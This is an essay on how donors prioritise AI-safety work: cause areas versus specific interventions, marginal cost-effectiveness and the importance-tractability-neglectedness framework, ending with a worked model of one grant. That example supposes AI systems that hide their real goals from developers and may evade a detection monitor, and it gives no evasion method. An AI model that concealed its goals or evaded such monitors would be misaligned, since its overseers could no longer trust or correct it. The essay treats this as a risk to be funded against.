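# Whether to compare specific AI safety interventions or whole cause areas

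## What is compared at each level

People who want to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have limited money and working time, and need a way to decide how to use them. Prioritisation means comparing the options by how much good each would do. Much of the writing on it comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of helping others. People in the movement compare options at very different scales. Some ask whether AI is a more pressing problem than pandemics, and others ask which of two research grants in the same field would do more good for the money.

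A donor with $10 million could rank AI risk against pandemics and global health, and give to the highest-ranked cause. She could instead choose AI safety first and rank the research areas within it: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), testing models for dangerous capabilities, and governance (laws, standards and institutions). Or she could rank specific projects, such as a two-year grant to one interpretability team and a campaign for one bill. All of these rankings would guide her, but only a ranking of projects would identify which recipients to fund.

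### Areas, interventions and the next dollar

A cause area is a broad problem on which people can spend money or careers, such as risks from AI, pandemics or global health. People draw the boundaries between cause areas differently. *Cause prioritization research* (Grace, 2014), an investigation published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, borrowed a definition from the charity evaluator GiveWell, under which people working on problems in the same cause are likely to deal with one another and judging their work takes overlapping knowledge. By that definition, AI risk and pandemics are separate causes, since a virologist's expertise is little help in judging an interpretability grant. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2026) notes in *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* that people typically define causes by who benefits: humans alive now, animals, or people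 in the far future. That puts AI and pandemics together under global catastrophic risks. People who work on AI safety usually treat AI risk as its own cause area.

A research area is a division within a cause area, such as interpretability or AI governance. An intervention is a specific thing that a donor can fund or a person can do, such as one research project, one organisation or one policy campaign. The boundary between the two is also blurry. For example, Rethink Priorities lists distributing bednets, lobbying for cage-free legislation and funding biosecurity research as specific interventions, but "biosecurity research" could cover hundreds of projects.

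A comparison is high-level or specific only relative to another comparison, so two people who both call for "more specific" comparisons may want quite different things. For example, alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Comparing it with governance is high-level relative to choosing between two interpretability projects, because alignment and governance each include many teams and methods. The same comparison is specific relative to comparing AI with pandemics, because alignment and governance work address many of the same dangers, and facts such as how soon very capable systems arrive are relevant to both.

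At every level, the quantity that matters to the donor is marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next unit of money or labour, rather than the average over what people have already spent. If B(x) is the total good a project does with x dollars, the average is B(x)/x and the marginal figure is the slope B′(x). Suppose a project does 100 units of good with its first $5 million and would do 20 more with another $5 million. Over the whole $10 million it averages 12 units per million dollars, but the second $5 million buys only 4 per million. A rival that delivers a steady 6 per million has half that average but is the better place for new money once the project has its first $5 million. Marcus Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, gives this as a reason to distrust models built on averages (Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*).

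The comparison also depends on the size of the gift. Ten million dollars is a small addition to global health funding, which totals billions a year, but it may be more than a five-person research team can use well. A donor who ranks projects therefore has to compare what each successive part of her money would achieve, and will probably fund several projects.

A cause area's marginal cost-effectiveness is defined only once we specify how the next dollar would be divided among its projects. If a share s<sub>i</sub> goes to project i, whose marginal cost-effectiveness is m<sub>i</sub>, the figure for the area is the weighted average Σ s<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>. A donor who can find the best project gets that project's m<sub>i</sub>, which may be far higher than the average. *Doing Prioritization Better* (Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, 2025) leaves open whether a ranking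 of causes reflects the average intervention in each cause or the best ones. Ranking causes by their average intervention could easily produce a different order from ranking them by their best.

### Three types of prioritisation work

*Doing Prioritization Better* divides prioritisation into three types. Cause prioritisation ranks causes. Within-cause prioritisation ranks interventions inside one cause. Cross-cause prioritisation ranks interventions from different causes against each other. The types depend on two separate choices, the size of the things being ranked and the range of causes they are drawn from. A grid of these choices shows where the donor's options fall.

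| Objects to rank | Inside one cause | Across causes |
|---|---|---|
| Broad areas | Alignment against governance (no name in the scheme) | Cause prioritisation: AI risk against pandemics and global health |
| Interventions | Within-cause prioritisation: one interpretability grant against another | Cross-cause prioritisation: an interpretability grant against a vaccine project |

People in AI safety argue most about which research areas deserve more funding, a type of comparison that has no name. In practice it counts as within-cause prioritization, because nobody doing it considers causes outside AI.

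People often confuse within-cause with cross-cause prioritisation because both produce a list of interventions, often with a figure for good done per dollar. But merging lists from different causes requires an exchange rate between their outcomes. An intervention's cost-effectiveness is e × V, where e is the amount of some outcome that a dollar buys and V is the value of one unit of that outcome. V cancels when two interventions produce the same outcome, so only the ratio of their e's matters. Comparing interventions that produce different outcomes also requires the ratio of their V's.

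Suppose, using invented numbers, that grant A would use the donor's $10 million to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2 in 100,000, and grant B would lower it by 1 in 100,000. A is twice as good as B however many people the catastrophe would kill. The Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity, saves a life for $3,000 to $5,000 by the figure Davis gives, so $10 million would save roughly 2,000 to 3,300 lives. If the AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, A saves 160,000 lives in expectation and B saves 80,000, both far more than the bednets. If it would kill 50 million, A saves 1,000 and B saves 500, both fewer than the bednets. The donor therefore needs an estimate of the death toll to compare either grant with bednets, but not to compare A with B.

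Even within a cause, the value of the outcome doesn't always cancel out. A grant to prevent humans from losing control of AI systems and a grant to prevent terrorists from using AI guard against catastrophes of different sizes. Comparing them therefore requires valuing both outcomes, much as if the grants belonged to separate causes.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Grace counted a comparison of reforestation with advocacy on one immigration law as "cause prioritization", although both are narrow interventions. The *Cause prioritization* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, uses the term for both the search for pressing problems and the comparison of interventions across causes. GiveWell's "cross-cutting" team has so far worked across parts of global health, which is a single cause.

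### Where the staff time goes

The Worldview Investigations Team also estimated how much staff time ten organisations spend on each type of work. The unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time. Nearly all the figures are as of March 2025.

| Organisation | Within causes | On causes | Across causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell (global health charities) | 39 | 0 | 0 |
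| Animal Charity Evaluators | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities (research in several causes) | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Global Priorities Institute (academic research, Oxford) | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Open Philanthropy (grantmaker, now Coefficient Giving) | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ambitious Impact (starts new charities) | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours (careers advice) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GovAI (research on AI governance) | 32 | 0 | 0 |
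| Longview Philanthropy (advises donors) | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| EA Funds (grantmaker) | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total as published** | **198.1 (89.4%)** | **19.5 (8.8%)** | **3.95 (1.8%)** |

The team acknowledges that these numbers are rough. They come mostly from public staff pages and brief exchanges with some of the organisations, and the list of organisations is illustrative. The last column actually adds up to 3.9. The count also omits individuals who weigh causes in their own time, which the team thinks is plausibly how most cause prioritisation happens.

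Some of the classifications are generous. The team counted all of GovAI's staff outside operations, plus a fraction of its affiliates and visiting fellows, although GovAI's researchers study the threats that AI may pose to security and probably spend little time ranking interventions. However, excluding GovAI lowers the within-cause share only to 87.6%.

The team estimated that 80,000 Hours' recent work involved about three FTEs on causes, one across causes and one within. In March 2025, the organisation announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people with the transition to artificial general intelligence (Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*), and the team reclassified all five FTEs as within-cause work. With the earlier split, the shares would be 87.6%, 10.2% and 2.2%, so the overall picture is again much the same.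 But the decision to focus on AI was itself a judgement about causes. It took a few people's time and redirected a whole organisation, which suggests that staff time is a poor measure of how much each type of work matters.

The cause-level figure depends mostly on the Global Priorities Institute, which supplies 15.8 of the 19.5 FTEs. By the team's own description, the institute generally did not compare causes by name but worked on foundational questions useful to anyone who does. It closed at the end of July 2025, according to its own history. Without it, work on causes falls to 3.7 FTEs, under 2% of the remaining total, though some of its researchers have presumably continued elsewhere. Cross-cause work is just as concentrated, with 3.3 of the 3.95 FTEs at Rethink Priorities itself. When Rethink Priorities argues that the movement does too little cross-cause work, it is therefore partly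 arguing for its own research. Its argument could still be right, and Grace had the impression in 2014 that philanthropists mostly compared options with similar goals and gave much less attention to priorities among larger causes.

A donor can find plenty of help once she has chosen AI, but little before then. At least 55 of the within-cause FTEs work only on AI: 32 at GovAI, 15 at an AI policy institute that Rethink Priorities sponsors, five at 80,000 Hours and three at Longview. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk staff would add more.

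### The dispute over the right level

The argument for comparing specific interventions starts from the fact that donors fund particular teams or campaigns, not AI safety as a whole. Rethink Priorities objects that a rough picture of the whole area often determines how much a team gets, although interventions within an area differ dramatically in cost-effectiveness and risk of harm. Davis, in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy*, goes further and argues that neglectedness and tractability can only be judged for a specific intervention at a particular moment. Global health receives billions of dollars a year and the Against Malaria Foundation is among the best-funded charities in effective giving, yet GiveWell still considers it worth more money. Similarly, a donor who knows that policy change is hard still knows very little about the prospects of one bill in one legislature this year.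 If she rules out an area after a quick look, she will miss the good projects in it.

Comparing cause areas, however, takes far fewer assessments. If there are three areas with a hundred fundable projects in each, the donor makes three assessments instead of three hundred. *Doing Prioritization Better* adds that people who start from interventions tend to list the ones they can already think of, so they might rank every neglected tropical disease and never consider AI. Grace argues that knowledge about causes lasts longer, because charities come and go, and that a funder has to make some choice of cause before it can build the expertise to judge projects there.

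It is less clear whether areas are also easier to assess. The Worldview Investigations Team tentatively suggests that it is often easier to sketch how much the world would gain from preventing dangerous AI than to estimate what one project would contribute, and likens this to modelling the climate rather than the weather. Grace thought that causes appear harder to prioritise than narrow interventions, because common measures are harder to find and because long-run effects that cancel out between similar projects do not cancel out between causes. Both can be right, because it may well be easier to gauge the size of one problem than to trace the effect of one grant, even though comparing two problems is harder than comparing two grants that address the same problem. A donor who knows the value of preventing an AI catastrophe also still needs to estimate how much adding $10 million to the effort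 would achieve.

As Davis points out, every dollar spent on one cause area is withheld from another, so a donor who commits to AI safety has already judged it against malaria, even if she never wrote the comparison down. She makes that judgement whether she compares whole cause areas or specific interventions. She can choose whether to also estimate the value of individual projects, and how useful that extra work is depends on how widely projects differ and how well anyone can identify the good ones in advance.

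## How high-level comparisons are made and what they leave out

Nobody can observe how much good another dollar would do in a field as large as AI safety, so people who compare whole areas usually estimate it from three quantities. Importance is the size of the problem, tractability is how easy it is to make progress on it, and neglectedness is how little money and labour it already receives. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, Open Philanthropy created this framework. 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

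### Three ratios

In the quantitative version, each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

When we multiply the three, the percentage solved and the percentage increase cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is marginal cost-effectiveness.

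In the calculus version, B(x) is again the good done with x dollars, and T is the good a complete solution would do. Then B′(x) = T × (x·B′(x)/T) × (1/x), where T is importance, x·B′(x)/T is tractability, and 1/x is neglectedness. Tractability here is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in spending.

Sasha Cooper (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, objected that quantities that cancel are irrelevant and that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in a fantasy series. Cooper is right about the algebra, so the factorisation is useful only if the three ratios are easier to estimate than their product, which is plausible for AI safety. Most people have no intuition about what an extra $1,000 would achieve there, but they can say something about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and roughly how much money goes into preventing one.

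80,000 Hours measures tractability, which it calls "solvability", by asking what fraction of the remaining problem we would expect to solve by doubling the resources that directly target it. When it adopted this definition in 2017 in place of a qualitative score, it explained that a doubling might solve 10% to 100% of a problem where progress is easy and only 1% of one where progress is slow. The average return on the added resources is the value of solving the whole problem, multiplied by the share that the doubling solves and divided by current spending.

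Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 1% | 5% |
| Current spending | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Good done by the doubling | 10 units | 5 units |
| **Good done per extra $1 million** | **0.05 units** | **0.005 units** |

A is ten times as cost-effective as B because its problem is ten times as large. Doubling spending would solve a smaller share of A's problem than of B's, but A's lower spending exactly offsets this.

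### Why a doubling

The donor from the previous section has $10 million, but doubling area A's funding would take $200 million. To apply the result to her, we need to know how returns change as funding grows. People usually assume that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of funding solves about the same share of the problem. Cotton-Barratt argued in *Areas of endeavour* that this should often be roughly true of the expected benefits of working on a problem of unknown difficulty.

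For example, suppose we either solve a problem or don't, and solving it could cost anything from $1 million to $1 trillion. We have no idea where in that range the true cost lies. The range contains about 20 doublings. If each is equally likely to contain the true cost, then each doubling of total spending adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether that doubling costs $1 million or $100 billion.

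Under logarithmic returns, the next $1 million in area A does about 0.072 units of good, and this falls to 0.036 by the time the area's funding has doubled. The donor's $10 million would average about 0.07 units per million, somewhat more than the 0.05 in the table. The same correction applies to B, so A remains ten times as good.

Some problems don't behave this way. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of removal is roughly proportional to the amount removed. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of producing and distributing a COVID vaccine, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had an appreciable chance.

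Cooper worries about problems where nearly all the value comes from solving them completely, and suggests AI safety as a possible example. If a slightly flawed solution is as bad as none, "1% solved" is worth nothing. I think the framework can handle this, because 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction. "Doubling solves 1%" then means that a doubling raises the probability of a complete solution by one percentage point, though somebody still has to estimate that probability.

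### Scores that add

The factors differ so much between problems that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where a two-point difference means a factor of ten. Since log(AB) = log A + log B, people can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion scores 4. For tractability, a problem scores 4 if doubling the resources spent on it would solve 1% of it, and 6 if doubling them would solve 10%.

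Interpolating between these values gives area A 5.4 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability, and area B 4 for neglectedness and 5.4 for tractability. The two scores add up to 9.4 for each area. A's importance score is two points higher, which gives the same factor of ten as before.

Comparing the importance of different causes requires an exchange rate between very different outcomes, and the 80,000 Hours scoring table has one built in. It gives the same score, 14, to a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction, 1 billion extra years of healthy life per year, and raising world economic output by $100 trillion a year. A reader who gives future generations less weight would need a different table. 80,000 Hours itself calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and says its choice of yardsticks is not fully up to date.

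The total score can also be converted back into an absolute figure. Solving a problem that scores zero on everything would yield 100 years of healthy life per year, doubling the effort on it would solve 0.01% of it, and a million people already work on it. One more person therefore adds 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000,000, or a hundred-millionth of a year of healthy life per year. A total score of 20 multiplies this by ten billion, giving 100 years of healthy life per year. 80,000 Hours uses such figures only as a sanity check and prefers relative comparisons.

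Even the relative comparisons are imprecise. 80,000 Hours' staff were reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differed by at least four points, a factor of 100, and treated three points or fewer as a close call, so A's tenfold advantage over B would be a close call. The organisation also weighs the scores against other judgements. In the comments on Cooper's essay, it told another reader that, overall, it already saw a narrower gap between AI safety and climate change than a naive application of the framework implies.

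### Where the boundary falls

An area's figure is a weighted average over its projects. Suppose doubling area A would take $200 million and do 10 units of good, and one $10 million project would account for 5 of those units. That project yields 0.5 units per $1 million, ten times the area's figure, while the other $190 million yields about 0.026 units per $1 million. The donor could fund the entire $10 million project, but the area's figure would not help her find it.

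The result also depends on where we draw an area's boundaries. Suppose we call area A "AI safety" and area B "pandemics", and split each in two while keeping the total value, spending and progress the same. Both the labels and the numbers are arbitrary.

| | Value of solving it | Share solved by doubling | Spending | Good per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety** | 1,000 | 1% | $200 million | 0.05 |
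| Technical research | 500 | 0.4% | $160 million | 0.0125 |
| Governance | 500 | 1.6% | $40 million | 0.2 |
| **Pandemics** | 100 | 5% | $1 billion | 0.005 |
| Vaccines | 50 | 2% | $800 million | 0.00125 |
| Disease surveillance | 50 | 8% | $200 million | 0.02 |

As a cause area, AI safety is still ten times as good as pandemics. But disease surveillance is now better than technical AI safety research, so a donor who chose AI safety from the ranking of cause areas and then funded technical research would have done more good by funding disease surveillance.

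80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole. Malaria is a promising part of global health, so its higher score is not wrong, but it is a mistake to compare a narrow problem with a broad one.

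A commenter on Kwa's post observed that changing the size of the problem leaves the product unchanged. If "solving AI safety" means achieving only half as much, its value falls from 1,000 to 500, but the same doubling now solves 2% of it instead of 1%, so the good done is still 10 units. Boundaries matter when they change where the extra money goes, or when the analyst uses different boundaries for different factors.

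In a 2025 post on pitfalls in these estimates, Lizka Vaintrob writes that people often judge a problem's importance using a broad definition but count only the money spent on a narrow version of it. In the invented example, someone might use the value and tractability of all AI safety but count only the $40 million for governance, which gives 0.25 units per $1 million, five times the correct figure for the area. The common remark that companies spend billions on AI while very few people work on AI safety may have the same flaw, if "AI safety" means technical research on catastrophic risks and excludes work on reliability and regulation.

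The three factors work badly for single projects, so splitting areas until each part is one project does not solve the boundary problem. A project that nobody has funded has no resources to double, and Cooper points out that the formula then divides by zero. A single poor person whom no charity has reached is also a completely neglected "problem", though helping her may be no more cost-effective than helping anyone else in poverty. 80,000 Hours avoids the zero by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. This assumption is reasonable for a whole area but doesn't help in assessing a new grant.

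### Guessing tractability

Analysts can roughly look up spending and can often estimate the size of a problem. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate because it concerns the future. According to 80,000 Hours, when a solution requires new techniques, the scores usually come from judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* says that very few people try to solve the equation.

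Kwa offers a way to guess a problem's tractability without studying it in detail. His baseline is a problem where doubling the resources solves an expected 10%. If another problem were ten times less tractable, it would take about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, to solve the same 10%. He thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than this, and that with 1,000 times the resources humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony. At the other extreme, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such opportunities are rare. So the tractability of most problems worth considering should fall within a 100-fold range.

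This would be a very useful shortcut, because importance and neglectedness vary much more, but a 100-fold range is still wide. If we guess the middle of the range for two areas, each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the ratio between them by a factor of 100. A factor of 100 is four points, the gap 80,000 Hours wanted before it trusted a ranking.

The range also assumes that someone has a way to attack the problem. Kwa excludes teleportation, for example, because physicists would not know how to begin. Vaintrob is concerned that some approaches can only solve part of a problem. She doesn't think any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk of AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable to roughly zero. An analyst who bases importance on the whole risk should therefore ask what fraction of it alignment research could affect.

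She also shows how the 100-fold range and loose boundaries can together inflate an area's score. Suppose the definition of area A expands to include neighbouring problems that are 1,000 times as valuable, receive almost no money and are nearly impossible to solve. Importance rises 1,000-fold and spending hardly changes. Tractability should fall 1,000-fold, since the money still goes to the same work, but an analyst relying on the shortcut would cut it by a factor of at most 100. Area A now appears to yield 0.5 units per $1 million instead of 0.05. This can happen unintentionally, since a field whose stated goal is to make the whole transition to advanced AI go well may already include aims that nobody today can affect.

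### Problems and solutions

Michael Dickens (2016) argued in *Evaluation Frameworks* that the three factors assess only causes, which are problems, and not interventions, which are solutions. But people generally support a particular solution, such as deworming treatments or a campaign for an immigration bill. He would use the framework for a rough overview, and directly estimate the marginal impact of interventions as soon as enough is known about them.

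He starts with what the intervention has achieved so far, then adjusts for the strength of the evidence and asks whether new money would do as much as past money. He had used a loose version of this procedure to choose Raising for Effective Giving, an organisation whose results he could judge partly by the money it had moved in earlier years.

80,000 Hours replied in the comments that the right method depends on what a donor is funding. It said direct cost-effectiveness analysis suits established interventions, but funders considering a new area or a start-up should look more at the area and the quality of the team. It added that donors fund organisations, which may change their interventions or move into adjacent ones, so a good area makes it more likely that the next thing they try will also be good. Another commenter answered that it makes no sense to reject an obviously strong intervention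 just because it lies outside the area being searched.

I think Dickens is right about interventions with a track record, but much of AI safety lacks the record his procedure needs. We can measure how much money a fundraising organisation moved last year, but not how much an interpretability team lowered the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of its career guide, similarly argues that insisting on rigorous evidence would rule out research and advocacy, because nobody can measure their effects in advance. But Dickens's objection doesn't depend on such evidence, because a donor can still make a rough estimate for a specific grant, and that estimate will be about what she is paying for.

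### When the stakes are high

John Halstead of the donor-advice organisation Founders Pledge argued in 2019 that the effective altruism movement relied far too heavily on the framework. An analyst who knows all three ratios already knows what another $1 million would achieve, so he saw no reason to calculate neglectedness separately. He preferred to define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, and to treat neglectedness as one factor affecting it, along with political opposition and the need for coordination. For expensive decisions, he wanted an in-depth analysis of marginal cost-effectiveness.

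One of his examples comes from the development economist Lant Pritchett, who compared research on economic growth with a programme of direct aid to poor households. The aid produced $1,720 of benefit for each $1,000 invested. Pritchett estimated that employing every economist in the world for 50 years cost about $300 billion, and that China's change of economic strategy added $14 trillion of output. If the economists' work had raised the probability of that change by only four percentage points, the expected benefit would be $560 billion, or about $1,870 per $1,000. The calculation leaves out the total size of the problem of poverty and the amount of money already spent on it.

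The example supports Halstead less than it seems to, because it gives the average return to a whole profession over half a century, while a donor wants to know what one more economist would add. If the early economists made the most important discoveries, that could be far less than the average. To correct for this, the donor would have to ask how crowded the field already is, which means considering neglectedness again.

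Halstead accepted that the three factors are useful when people have no intuition about the effect of extra money. His broader criticism still holds, because it is about how much work should go into a large decision. A funder allocating tens of millions of dollars can afford to investigate what the money would buy in each area, which would inform the decision better than three quick scores.

### Assessing solutions without saying so

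Michael Plant disagreed with the premise that Dickens and Halstead shared. In *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, he argues that assessing problems and assessing solutions are mostly the same activity. He thinks an analyst must have some solutions in mind to score tractability, because he can't see where else the numbers would come from. On this view, "Poverty is a higher priority than climate change" means that the best known solutions to poverty are more cost-effective than the best known solutions to climate change.

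Plant allows one exception, which is that we can sometimes rule out a problem because we know something about all of its solutions. His examples are American gun control, where he thinks opposition would defeat any political effort; climate change, which some people believe others will address regardless of what they themselves do; and saving a rare species of beetle, where even complete success might do too little good. After this screening, he says, people intuitively compare the best solutions for the remaining problems, then make explicit estimates.

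80,000 Hours' own practice supports Dickens. To assess tractability, it generally looks for the best interventions and evaluates their potential and their likelihood of success. In its exchange with him, it defended the framework by saying that the effectiveness of the best interventions is closely related to the tractability score. This fairly answers the charge that the factors leave out solutions, but it also means that the score is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of those solutions.

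However, I don't think Plant is entirely right. The numbers could instead come from general assumptions about how often a doubling of effort pays off, as in Kwa's argument. That gives a very rough estimate, but it doesn't require a list of projects. The return to a doubling is also different from the return to the best solution, because the best solution may absorb only a small part of the money, as with the $10 million project in area A.

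Plant's most serious practical worry remains despite both points. If people discard an area because they failed to think of its best intervention, they have little reason to look there again. He suspects this partly explains why effective altruists overlooked mental health. The same could happen to a research area within AI safety if nobody has proposed its best project yet.

### Whether concrete estimates are always better

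Vaintrob still considers the framework useful for quick comparisons of well-defined, fairly narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. She thinks the results should change people's minds less when the problems are broader, more speculative or less alike in structure. She worries that the numbers may simply reflect the author's existing opinion while appearing to be independent evidence.

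A commenter on her post went further and called estimates for concrete interventions strictly better. The commenter argued that cost-effectiveness already equals the product of the three factors, so the analyst may as well use whatever parameters are easiest to define for the intervention. To learn about a whole area, the commenter would estimate the cost-effectiveness of a few interventions that are representative, receive much of the funding or might be the best.

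"Strictly better" seems too strong to me. Someone has to choose which interventions to estimate, and for a new field there may be none to choose from. Concrete estimates can also contain guesses as bad as any tractability score. But the commenter's approach shows what the money would pay for, so other people can check the guesses.

Vaintrob suggested something between the two. For technical AI safety research aimed at catastrophic risks, she described doubling the field as adding about 400 full-time researchers, spread across the existing types of work. Their first year might be worth about as much as a year of the current field's work, or perhaps half as much with diminishing returns. The analyst can then estimate the value of what the field achieved last year. This is still a high-level comparison, but the analyst has to describe what the extra resources would do.

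Of the framework's factors, tractability is the one people are most likely to guess, which matters especially for comparisons within AI safety. When two research areas reduce the same risk, the value of preventing the catastrophe is the same for both, and the donor can find rough figures for how many people work in each. The ranking then depends mostly on tractability. The framework is therefore more informative when she compares AI with malaria than when she compares interpretability with governance.

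## What a precise model of an AI safety intervention must contain

Few people can say what would happen if the whole field of AI safety doubled in size. It is easier to describe what one team would do with a grant and list everything that must go right for the grant to lower the chance of a catastrophe. Each item on that list becomes an input to the model.

Suppose a team of interpretability researchers asks the donor for her $10 million to build a monitor that detects when an AI system is hiding its real goals from its developers. Six inputs determine how much the project lowers the probability of a catastrophe. The values here are invented.

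| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.1 |
| Share of that probability that comes from systems hiding their goals | 0.3 |
| Chance that the team builds a monitor that works | 0.2 |
| Chance that developers adopt a working monitor, or governments require one | 0.3 |
| Fraction of the hidden-goals risk that the monitor removes if adopted | 0.1 |
| Share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway | 0.5 |

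0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00009

The project would lower the probability of catastrophe by 9 in 100,000, from 10% to 9.991%. That is 9 in a million per $1 million. Leaving an input out of the model is the same as setting it to 1, so a donor who left out adoption would overestimate the project's value more than threefold.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose developers are equally likely to turn out careful or careless. With careful developers, the probability of catastrophe is 4% and the chance of adoption is 50%. With careless ones, the figures are 16% and 10%. The averages are 10% and 30%, as in the table, but the monitor is more likely to be adopted when the danger is lower. Calculating each case separately, then averaging, gives 5.4 in a million per $1 million instead of 9.

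### Where the inputs could come from

The probability of catastrophe has received the most attention, though the evidence is all expert or forecaster opinion. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), an EA Forum post by a university student, collects several figures. In a forecasting tournament whose results were published in 2023, people with strong records on other questions gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while domain experts gave 3%. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median of 5% and a mean of about 9%. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% in 2022. The highest figure is 66 times the lowest, though the groups didn't all answer the same question, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone. Debate may not narrow the range much, since the tournament's participants deliberated before giving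 their final answers and still disagreed most about AI extinction.

Estimating the share that comes from hidden goals requires dividing the total among different failures, such as loss of control, misuse by terrorists and war. Forecasters could split their own totals, with help from researchers who study how each failure would unfold. Many models don't make this division. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how an AI company should divide its computing power, treats the whole danger as misalignment. That sets the share to 1, which suits Gan's question but doesn't help a donor choose between a monitor and a safeguard against terrorists.

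Funders are well placed to estimate whether research will succeed, because they see many proposals and can check what became of them. They could record a probability of success for each grant and score it later, but they would first have to define success, for example as a monitor that catches 80% of the deceptions that testers plant in a model. A commenter from the funding platform Manifund, replying to Trazzi (2025) in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, compared AI safety funding to early-stage venture investment in unproven teams and ideas. The comparison suggests that even good records would leave wide uncertainty.

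Adoption depends on people outside the project. Staff at AI companies could say what evidence would persuade them to use a monitor and how much extra computing cost they would accept, and legislative staff could say whether a requirement has any chance of passing. Their answers would be more useful before the research starts, when the team can still change the design.

Experiments today can measure only one of the three numbers needed to estimate the fraction of risk that the monitor removes. Independent testers could train models to conceal a goal and measure how often the monitor catches them. The donor must also estimate the chance that it would work equally well on future systems, which may be much better at evading it, and how often developers would act on its alarms. If the monitor catches 80% of planted deceptions, has a 25% chance of working equally well on far more capable systems,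 and prompts developers to act half the time, the fraction is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Hazem combines success, adoption and risk reduction into a single number, the percentage by which AI risk falls when cumulative research effort doubles. His default is 5%, based on a forum commenter's suggestion of 5–10%, and he says nobody has measured it. If the three inputs were separated, we could at least see which experts to ask, though the guess would not become reliable.

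The share that would not have happened anyway depends on what other funders and researchers would do. Major grantmakers could tell the donor whether they would fund the project without her, and AI companies know whether they are already building something similar. Hazem assumes 30% for a new researcher and calls this a judgement call. He cites figures from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of people working in research grows 1.25-fold. But a growing surplus of applicants could equally mean that someone else would take the job.

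Even a model's cost estimate can be wrong. In the discussion of Trazzi's question, Michael Dickens shared a rough model of AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark on AI and animal welfare. In reply to a question, one of the benchmark's contributors said the project had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed.

### Timing, crowding and other safeguards

A monitor that arrives after the first dangerous systems is much less useful. If there is a 25% chance that the project finishes too late to help, its value falls from 9 to 6.75 in a million per $1 million. Timing matters even more for training new people. Hazem gives the example of a student who graduates in 2029 and has 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence arrives. Because new graduates produce less than experienced researchers, he counts those years as 1.7 years of average research.

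Gan finds a related advantage in doing safety research early, because the knowledge it produces reduces every later danger. In his scenario, AI capabilities advance over 18 months from automated coding to systems that outperform top experts. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, and moving more of it early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, not as estimates of the actual probability.

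The two results also show a limit of the six-input formula. In the formula, tripling the probability of catastrophe triples the value of a project. In Gan's scenario, the reduction only slightly more than doubles, from 11 percentage points to 24. When the world is very dangerous, another catastrophe often happens later even if one is prevented. The formula therefore works best when the total risk is fairly low.

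Diminishing returns matter for the whole field as well as for a single project. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a 2022 forum post, divided the chance that alignment researchers avert disaster by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would, so one more researcher adds less than the average.

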